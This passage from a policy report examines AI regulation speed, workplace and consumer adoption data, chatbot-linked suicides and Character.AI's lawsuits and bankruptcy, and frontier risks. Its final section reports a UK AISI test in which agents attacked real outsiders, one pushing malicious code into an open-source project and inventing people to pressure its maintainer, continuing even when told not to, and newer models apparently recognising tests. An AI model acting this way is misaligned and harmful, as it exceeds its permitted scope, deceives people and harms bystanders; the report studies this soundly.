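At the federal level, the evidence for political choice is stronger. Four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared, whereas California passed a frontier law and brought it into effect within one year. Congress has had many proposals to draw on, since state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to McGuire. House Democrats rejected the draft of June 2026 within hours, although Trahan, a fellow Democrat, had helped to write it. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according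 to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House members could agree on a matter connected with AI before they agreed on rules for AI itself, since they passed a bill in September on what data centres pay for electricity while 11 AI bills were waiting for a vote that same week.

Slow procedure and political choice can also reinforce each other. When a bill has to pass through many stages, its opponents have many chances to stop it, and at each stage they can argue that the technology has moved on and the bill needs more study.

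In Europe, about half of the six years and seven months for stand-alone high-risk systems comes after the Act entered into force. The Act took 39 months to get from proposal to that point. Lawmakers then gave companies 24 months to prepare, and the Omnibus added 16. It is debatable whether the last 16 months count as delay or choice. The standards were late, but lawmakers could have let the duties begin without them, though that would have left companies unsure how to comply.

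Several kinds of data would help to separate delay from choice:

- Researchers could record when each AI bill first had enough votes to pass, and how long it then took for its duties to apply. If most bills have the votes but arrive too late, procedure is the problem. If most never get the votes, or die by veto, faster procedure would change little.
- They could compare AI bills with other bills of similar length and complexity in the same legislature. A legislature that takes three years over everything is slow, while one that takes three years only over duties for AI companies may not want those duties.
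- They could check each law on the day its duties begin, and see how many of its definitions no longer fit and which serious risks it misses. Many obsolete duties would be good evidence that technology had outrun the law.
- They could list harmful incidents that happened after someone had proposed a relevant duty but before it applied. Incidents that fall in the gap before an already adopted duty takes effect show the cost of delay. Where legislators had considered the duty and voted it down, the incident shows the cost of their choice.

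There are still too few AI laws for firm statistics. The Illinois audits and the EU's high-risk duties start within a month of each other around the end of 2027, which will be an early chance to run the third of these checks. If the current trend continues, the best models will by then score about 183, some 30 points above the record on the day the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

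## What usage data show about adoption at work and in institutions

The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and at home. Their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Researchers measure adoption in four main ways. They count the people or firms that use AI at all, ask how often they use it, estimate the share of working hours in which it helps, or look at how much of a task people delegate to it. The same person can score high on one measure and low on another. A lawyer who polishes one email a month with a chatbot counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours of AI-assisted work. Another who spends five minutes a day instructing an AI agent to draft contracts also adds few hours,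 even though she delegates most of the drafting.

### Users and hours

The economists now repeat their survey every quarter with about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 62% of adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. It puts adult use in August 2024 at 45%, above the 40% first published, so comparing 62% with the original 40% would overstate the growth.

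In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week, as Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve.

In their data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate hours of AI use by asking workers how many days they used AI in the past week and roughly how long they actively used it each day. Someone who answers "every workday" and "15 minutes to 1 hour" could have used AI for anything from 1.25 to 5 hours in a five-day week. The series uses the midpoint, about 3.1 hours.

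The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that workers used AI for 6.3% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in late 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Workers' estimates of the time they had saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of all hours.

Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives a rough idea of how much each user relies on AI:

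- Late 2024: 4.1 / 28.2 ≈ 14.5% of a user's working hours
- Mid-2026: 6.3 / 39.2 ≈ 16% of a user's working hours

In a 40-hour week, that is a rise from just under six hours to a little over six. Time saved, calculated the same way, was about two and a quarter hours per user in both periods, so most of the growth came from new users. Over the same time, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by roughly 24 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much better models did not save the average user more time, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But people who started later may be less keen than the early users, so those with the most practice could have gained more than the average shows.

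Microsoft publishes a different estimate, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the share at 17.8% worldwide and 31.3% in the United States. The figures rose to 18.8% and 33.0% the next quarter, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Use averaged 28.8% in the richer countries of the global North and 16.2% in the global South.

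Microsoft's figure for the United States is barely half the 62% that Bick and colleagues found in the same quarter. This may be partly because Microsoft counts only selected websites and apps, and leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists these limits and adds that some countries without enough data get a regional average instead of their own estimate.

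### Why surveys of firms disagree

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and gets about 20,000 responses each time. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Yet the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which surveyed business executives in November 2025, estimated that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted AI.

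Allen thinks the main reason is that most firms are tiny but most people work for large ones. For example, an economy might have one firm of 1,000 people and 99 firms of five. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms have adopted it, but two thirds of workers work for a firm that has.

Firm size explains less of the gap than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census Bureau's data by employment, which raises the share from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from who answers and how they understand the question. Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, while people who answer the Census survey may mention only substantial uses.

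Small changes in a survey's wording can have large effects on measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share of manufacturers that reported using AI more than doubled. The new wording alone could have triggered a law that applied once 10% of manufacturers used AI.

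In the European Union, 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Denmark had the highest share, at 42%, and Romania the lowest, at 5.2%. Denmark's share rose 14.5 points in one year, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The EU average isn't comparable with the similar US average, because Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, and over half of American firms have fewer than five.

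| Source | What it measures | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | US adults who use generative AI | May 2026 | 62% |
| St. Louis Fed | US workers who use it for their jobs | May 2026 | 45% |
| FRED Blog | US workers who used it for work last week | Q2 2026 | 39.2% |
| FRED Blog | US working hours assisted by it | Q2 2026 | 6.3% |
| 凤凰网 | US residents aged 15–64 who used it, by Microsoft's estimate | Q2 2026 | 33.0% |
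| Census Bureau | US firms that use AI | December 2025–May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Bonney and colleagues | US firms that use AI, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Allen | The same, from the survey of executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| The Brussels Times | EU firms with ten or more employees that use AI | 2025 | 20% |

Even firms that use AI often confine it to a few business functions, such as sales. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer.

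### How much people delegate

AI companies can see how much their users leave to the model, which surveys rarely ask about. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) uses a continuous sample of conversations with Claude, which automated classifiers sorted by output, purpose and autonomy. The autonomy scale runs from 1, where Claude decides nothing for itself, to 5, where it decides almost everything.

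Sessions in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work alone for hours, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chats. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For a blog post, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human instruction. A gap remained even when both ran on the same model, so product design affects how much people delegate, and a regulator who tested only the model would miss this effect.

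In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that users worked jointly with Claude in slightly more than half of conversations on its website. Use by customers who connect their own software to Claude was mostly automated.

Delegating work to AI agents also makes hours of use a worse measure of adoption. Bick and colleagues ask only about time workers spend actively using AI, so an agent that works all night adds almost nothing to the hours they count. At Anthropic, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked by August 2026, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They also calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A rule that requires a human to approve an AI's decisions may therefore achieve little unless someone checks how much of the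 AI's output that person reads.

Company data are less reliable on who uses AI. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT into work tasks, and other researchers did the same for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared these three datasets with their own survey and found that no two of the four agreed closely (every correlation was below 0.4). More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that the US Labor Department's database lists for occupations employing only 2.4% of workers.

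A classifier sees the text of a conversation but usually not the user's job. A lawyer revising a contract and a nurse revising a leaflet can both look like editors. Bick and colleagues think conversation data are better suited to measuring basic activities. The sources agree more about activities than about occupations, and writing is the most common use at work in both the ChatGPT data and earlier rounds of the survey. A regulator who wanted to know whether nurses or judges rely on AI would have to ask them.

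### Fast and slow workplaces

Bick and colleagues compared occupations by showing nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their line of work and asking which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them.

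AI adoption is far higher in computing than in other fields. The St. Louis Fed's article puts it at 87% for computer scientists in research and 85% for information security analysts. Across computer and mathematical occupations, AI assisted 15.1% of working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 9.7% two quarters earlier. Adoption can evidently speed up quickly in a sector with few barriers, although a quarterly figure for one group of occupations rests on a small sample.

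Healthcare support staff have been much slower to adopt AI. Only 10% of licensed practical nurses use it for work. Among medical secretaries and administrative assistants, the rate is 17%, far below the 61% in a standard prediction based on which of their tasks AI could do. Adoption is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance. Bick and colleagues point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that safety and regulation slow AI adoption, because AI could apparently do much more of this work than people let it do.

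But high stakes do not always slow adoption. About 71% of special education teachers use AI at work, roughly double the predicted rate, and workers also use it more than predicted to research laws and precedents. Bick and colleagues observe that adoption tends to exceed predictions where workers have a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that a doctor can consult a chatbot without waiting for the hospital to buy anything. A nurse or medical secretary who must follow set procedures has less opportunity to do so.

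Evidence on courts and public agencies is thinner. The Census Bureau and Eurostat survey businesses, so their figures don't cover courts that use AI to help decide bail or welfare offices that use it to assess claims. Surveys of workers include public employees, but only in small numbers. Poleg, a writer who charted the American data by industry, found that the time saved in one sector seemed to fall from 2.3% to 0.7% of hours within a year, and attributed the drop to chance. The survey in which half of government employees used AI at least several times a week doesn't distinguish between drafting a memo and deciding a claim.

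### Productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites an estimate that AI use in August 2024 raised American labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. AI assisted 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, so the estimate is equivalent to assuming that an assisted hour is 25% more productive. On the same assumption, the 6.3% of hours assisted in 2026 would raise productivity by about 1.6 points. Workers' own estimates of time saved are similar, at 2.2% of hours.

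Either gain would be large for a technology that reached most people less than four years ago. But neither is a measurement of output, and workers may misjudge the time they save or spend it on something else. Allen cites research in which senior leaders expected larger productivity gains and lower employment from AI than workers did.

The companies that rely most on AI report bigger changes. At Anthropic, which sells the AI tools its employees use, employees have produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools, so hiring more productive people cannot explain the increase. Other changes at the fast-growing company still could, and the additional code may not be more valuable.

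Other companies seem to gain most when they change how they work. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 businesses that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, much as factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity. Interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. Because all 58 businesses were Anthropic customers, the interviews are better evidence of how companies succeed with AI than of how many succeed.

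### What a regulator can learn

These data show that most American workplaces do not yet depend on AI, that software is far ahead of healthcare support, and that use is growing everywhere, but they do not show where AI makes consequential decisions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that the US government and the public lack detailed, timely and impartial data on how AI affects workers and firms.

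Company data are the most detailed, but each company's data cover only its own customers. Anthropic linked its usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out people who rarely used Claude. Publication is voluntary, so a company can change its methods between reports, as Anthropic did in June, or stop publishing when the results become embarrassing.

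Representative surveys avoid these problems but are slower and less precise. When Bick and colleagues added questions about individual tasks in August 2025, ChatGPT was almost three years old and companies had released several generations of models. They needed four rounds of interviews to get enough answers to compare occupations.

Developers' usage data and surveys both reveal little about how people use open-weight models. A developer receives no record of what people do with a copy on their own computers. A survey may count someone who runs such a model at work, but it will not show what the model did, and criminals have no reason to answer survey questions truthfully.

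Hardly any of these data cover harm. In a survey of hospitals, Epic's sepsis tool would have counted as successful adoption while it was missing two thirds of cases. Finding the problem required comparing the tool's alerts with patients' outcomes.

### What mandatory reports would have to contain

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. They favour evidence-seeking policies, whose main purpose is to find out what AI is doing before the government decides how strictly to regulate it. They also argue that any measure of adoption should account for how intensively people use AI, whether it assists or replaces them, and how much depends on the result. A law that required companies to report on usage could cover all three.

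Information about AI use is split between developers and their customers. An AI developer knows how many customers it has and how much they use its models, but often not what they use them for. A hospital knows that it uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and can find out later whether the model was right. Developers could therefore report how much their models are used, by product and by type of customer, and how much of that use comes from agents working without supervision. They would also have to report their own internal use of models, which customer surveys cannot detect.

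Organisations that use AI for consequential decisions would report on those decisions. A hospital might state how many patients a tool had assessed, how often staff overrode it, how long they spent on each review, and how many serious errors they found. Because the duty would fall on the hospital, it would also apply if the hospital ran an open-weight model on its own computers. Reports would need to include the number of patients as well as the number of errors, since ten errors in 100 cases are much more worrying than ten in a million. Hospitals would also need to use the same definitions, or their totals would be as hard to compare as today's surveys of firms.

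Such reports would be costly for small organisations, so a law might exempt them or let regulators survey a sample instead. If every reported error brought a penalty, organisations would also have a reason to look less hard for errors. Regulators could reduce this problem by auditing some reports and punishing concealment more severely than errors.

Privacy limits what developers can report. Anthropic found that conversations shift at weekends towards emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Few people would ask about such things freely if a government agency could read their conversations, so developers should send the agency only totals. Small totals can still identify people. If only one hospital in a region uses AI to prescribe psychiatric drugs, a regional figure reveals that hospital's practice and perhaps something about its patients.

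Statisticians usually protect privacy by merging or withholding data on small groups. Anthropic merged occupations with few respondents when it published its survey. But a new and dangerous use will also start with a small group, so the public figures would hide the uses regulators most want to see early. One solution is to give a few inspectors confidential access to the details of high-stakes uses and publish only the totals. This would work better for hospitals and insurers, which already keep records of their decisions, than for private chats. Linking chats to people's occupations would make the figures more accurate, but companies would have to collect more personal data. A voluntary survey, in which users agree to the link, is less intrusive, though the people who agree may not be typical.

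### The result that would count against slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will be slow in consequential uses, so a rise in the number of lawyers who draft emails with AI would not prove them wrong. Repeated reports from a representative sample of hospitals, courts and welfare agencies could do so if they showed that, within two years of a new kind of AI tool's release, most of these institutions were letting it decide who gets treatment, bail or benefits, that staff seldom reviewed its decisions properly, and that most had started doing so before anyone independent had tested the tool. New York's RAISE Act, one of the faster AI laws, will have taken 22 months from its proposal until its first duties take effect. If adoption were as fast as in this example, a legislature that waited for evidence of it before proposing a law would be regulating decisions that most of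 these institutions had already handed over to AI.

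## Consumer chatbots as a test of slow adoption

People can use a chatbot on their own phones without the approval that a hospital or court must give before its staff can formally rely on an AI tool. According to Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025), ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million by October 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

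ChatGPT's growth slowed after October 2025. It had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*, so it gained 300 million in the six months to October. The next 200 million took about ten months. CTV News reported 900 million for late February 2026, and The Information reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to a billion, seven months after OpenAI's target date. Some of the jump to 1.2 billion two months later may come from a change in counting, since the word "collective" suggests that OpenAI included users of its other products.

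Other companies' AI products have also gained users quickly. Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October 2026, after gaining 350 million in a year, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. In about six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can act for its user online, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

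These are the companies' own figures, and they measure different things. Gemini's users include people who open it only once a month, while Muse's accounts include those of people who set one up and never returned. The totals can't be added together, because many people use several chatbots. But Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in spring 2026 also equals about a billion people.

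### Faster than computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, compares generative AI with older technologies by the same measure, the share of American adults who used each. About 40% used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and personal computers reached about 20% three years after the first IBM PC. The nearest figure for smartphones is for ownership, not use. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults had one in 2011, four years after the first iPhone. Use of generative AI reached 62% in three and a half years.

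The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, since the internet was already decades old in 1995 and companies sold language models before ChatGPT. But the differences are large enough that generative AI has very probably reached people faster than any of the other three. It has also spread faster than Facebook, which passed a billion monthly users in 2012, six years after opening to the general public. OpenAI passed a billion weekly users in less than four years.

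Chatbots spread quickly partly because they needed no new equipment. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500, while most new ChatGPT users already had a phone or computer and could start for free. In early 2026, OpenAI had just over 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users.

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology studies, calls the adoption of generative AI "totally normal, and boring even". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), a talk he gave to historians in November, describes adoption as a social process in which information spreads and people learn. Hype gets people to experiment, and early adopters show others what a tool can do. Most people wait until its usefulness is obvious, then keep what works for them and stop using the rest. Vinsel thinks generative AI has followed this pattern so far.

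Vinsel's account explains how people decide, but it does not imply any particular speed of adoption. When a tool is free and takes a minute to try, a billion people can adopt it within a few years through the same ordinary process. People also judge usefulness for themselves, and a lonely person might find a chatbot excellent company and still be worse off for using it.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI use is still shallow. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (Lambert, 2026), he describes taking a few weeks off for his wedding and using AI only for search and creative work such as a seating chart. He calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and expects it to spread through society over about 50 years, although he thinks it is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity for office work. One person's experience is weak evidence, but surveys also find that AI assists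 with only a small share of working hours.

Chatbots may therefore have spread faster than earlier technologies while changing most users' lives very little. For lawmakers, it matters more whether the next product will spread as quickly. If chatbots grew because people already had phones and internet connections, later consumer AI products will have the same advantage, as Muse has already shown.

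### What 0.15% of users means

A product that most people use lightly can still seriously harm a few of them, and a small share of a billion users is a lot of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still held for 1.2 billion users, the number of people each week would be

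0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000

With 800 million users in October 2025, the figure was 1.2 million. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would now be about 840,000 people a week, and that 0.15% seemed to have an unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so their numbers cannot be added.

The 1.8 million figure is a rough estimate. It comes from applying a 2025 rate to a larger group of users, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed. OpenAI's detection system also makes mistakes, which affect the estimate a great deal when what it looks for is rare.

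Suppose 0.1% of the 1.2 billion users, or 1.2 million people, discussed suicidal plans in a given week. Suppose also that the system correctly flagged 80% of them, or 960,000, and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, or about 840,000. It would flag about 1.8 million people in total, which matches the published rate of 0.15%, but nearly half would be false alarms. It would also miss 240,000 people who were in danger.

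Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because people bring their troubles to a chatbot as they do to friends and doctors. According to the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, more than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in a typical year, so any service with a billion users will have many who are at risk. A chatbot could also save lives by persuading people to get help.

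To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions. OpenAI could make this easier by releasing a safety update to randomly chosen users first. With users' consent, researchers could then check whether people with the update needed emergency treatment for self-harm more or less often than people without it. If the rates differed, the update would be the likely cause.

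The 1.8 million figure is better evidence of how many vulnerable people depend on one company's design choices. OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. In deliberately difficult test conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. The 9% failure rate on the test does not apply to the 1.8 million, because ordinary conversations are easier. Judging the replies is also hard, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

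Consumer chatbots reach users without an intermediary, such as a hospital, that could test them first. An update can therefore spread a flaw or a correction to hundreds of millions of people at once. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI set out a 120-day plan to improve protections for teenagers and people in crisis, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI published results within eight weeks. Legislatures rarely work that fast, but a company can decide when to begin. OpenAI announced the plan a week after it was sued by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. The company denies that ChatGPT was responsible for his death (Fortune, 2026). It has acknowledged that its filters sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and that it needed to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

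### Character.AI and the first companion chatbot laws

Companion chatbots offer company and conversation, often in the voice of a fictional character. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, started one of the best-known services, Character.AI, in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

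In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that she argued for strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if the company was not careless. Other families also sued. Law360 reported a suit in Texas in December 2024, and its page on *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports three more, in Colorado and New York, in September 2025.

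States began legislating soon after Garcia sued. New York's governor proposed rules for AI companions in January 2025, and they took effect that November. Companies must have a procedure to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It adds protections for children, including reminders to take breaks, and lets people sue if a violation injures them.

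| Event | Date | Months since Character.AI opened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI opens to the public | September 2022 | 0 |
| Sewell Setzer dies | February 2024 | 17 |
| Megan Garcia sues | October 2024 | 25 |
| New York and California bills proposed | January 2025 | 28 |
| New York's duties begin | November 2025 | 38 |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | 38 |
| California's duties begin | January 2026 | 40 |
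| Character.AI agrees to settle with Garcia and other families | January 2026 | 40 |
| Character.AI files for bankruptcy | October 2026 | 49 |

The first of these laws took effect 38 months after Character.AI opened and 21 months after Setzer's death. New York's law took effect ten months after it was proposed, and California's took 12. The other 28 of those 38 months passed before either state proposed its law. Legislating faster would therefore have saved much less time than noticing the danger earlier. Regular reports from chatbot companies might have helped, but OpenAI published its estimates of suicidal conversations only in October 2025, almost three years after it released ChatGPT. Between the end of March and early October that year, while California was considering SB 243, ChatGPT gained 300 million weekly users.

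Character.AI changed its service before California's law applied. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 24 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) links the decision to lawsuits and pressure from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September, and a Senate bill in October proposed banning AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

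Character.AI needed less than four weeks to carry out the change, but did not announce it until a year after Garcia sued. In a separate lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General said that the change was not a complete ban and that Character.AI had no effective way to keep out children under 13. An age limit does little if a child can get around it by entering a false date of birth.

Existing liability law let families sue before any legislature had passed a new statute. In May 2025 the Florida judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle it along with four others. But a settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused a death, or what a chatbot company owes its users. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects litigation to continue for a long time.

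Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also mentions the high cost of running the business. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company conceded in its filings that it would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can force an unsafe product off the market.

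The product may well survive. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer won the platform on 2 December with a bid of over $32 million, while Disney won a licence to some of its technology and other assets for $20 million. The platform's sale includes 21 million user accounts. State regulators object, and a December court hearing is still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

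Together the two bids come to about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation. Anyone with an unsettled claim against Character.AI now has to compete with its other creditors for that money. Making companies pay for harm after it happens works poorly when a company can gain millions of users and run out of money in little more than four years.

### Which part of the slow-adoption claim survives

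The quick spread of consumer chatbots refutes any general claim that AI takes decades to reach people. It also undermines the idea that AI reaches high-stakes uses last. Suicidal teenagers were talking to chatbots long before most hospitals had a policy on chatbots, and those conversations are as consequential as many hospital decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower prediction, that institutions will be slow to adopt AI for consequential tasks. Consumer use does not contradict this. A billion people can use chatbots at home without any court letting AI decide who gets bail, or any insurer reorganising its claims department. Lawmakers may still have time to watch and learn where an institution has to approve a new use, but they have much less time where individuals can start on their own.

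The Character.AI case gives little support to following the frontier instead. The company had about 70 employees in 2025, and a law that applied only to developers of the most capable models would probably not have covered it. The danger depended more on the users' ages, the length of the conversations and how the company designed its characters than on the model's capability.

A law that follows adoption suits this kind of harm better if its duties begin early. They could apply from a product's launch, or from a user count low enough to include a service with 21 million accounts. The EU's threshold for very large online platforms, 45 million users, is more than twice that. Lawmakers who wait for a product to become popular before proposing any duties will usually be late. Muse gained its first 10 million accounts in six weeks, while the duties in New York's companion law began ten months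 after the law was proposed.

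## Catastrophic risks that arrive with capability, before wide adoption

The danger from companion chatbots grew with the number of vulnerable people who used them. Other dangers need hardly any users. A very capable model could do large-scale harm before most people have heard of it, in three main ways:

- One capable person or group could misuse it, for instance to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. This risk follows proliferation, because it depends on who can get the capability.
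- An AI agent could act harmfully while its developer is testing it or using it internally. This risk follows the capability frontier, including models that the public never sees.
- A thief could steal the model's weights. The frontier determines what there is to steal, and the developer's security determines how hard it is. A theft turns a capability that one company controls into one that has begun to proliferate.

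None of these risks depends on how quickly hospitals and courts adopt AI, though the pace of adoption affects how well those institutions can defend themselves. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede this for misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

### Agents that attacked outsiders during tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, set seven models a hacking exercise in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. To see the most the models could do, AISI left them connected to the internet and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with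 Anthropic's Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats. The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm.

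AISI accepts part of the blame. A mistake in the instructions for some runs led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet connection. An agent on a long task works from summaries of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still went on with the attack in every replay, even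 with all 16. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 replays. A regulator who judged this model by its answers to questions would have badly underestimated the danger.

To find out whether other models behave like this, the researchers wrote 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four tried in at most 1% of runs, and three of them were Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5.

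Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this rapid drop reflects better behaviour and how much reflects models recognising a test, because the newer Anthropic models also reasoned much more often that somebody might be testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fake. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might get past those obstacles.

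### How OpenAI and Anthropic lost track of their agents

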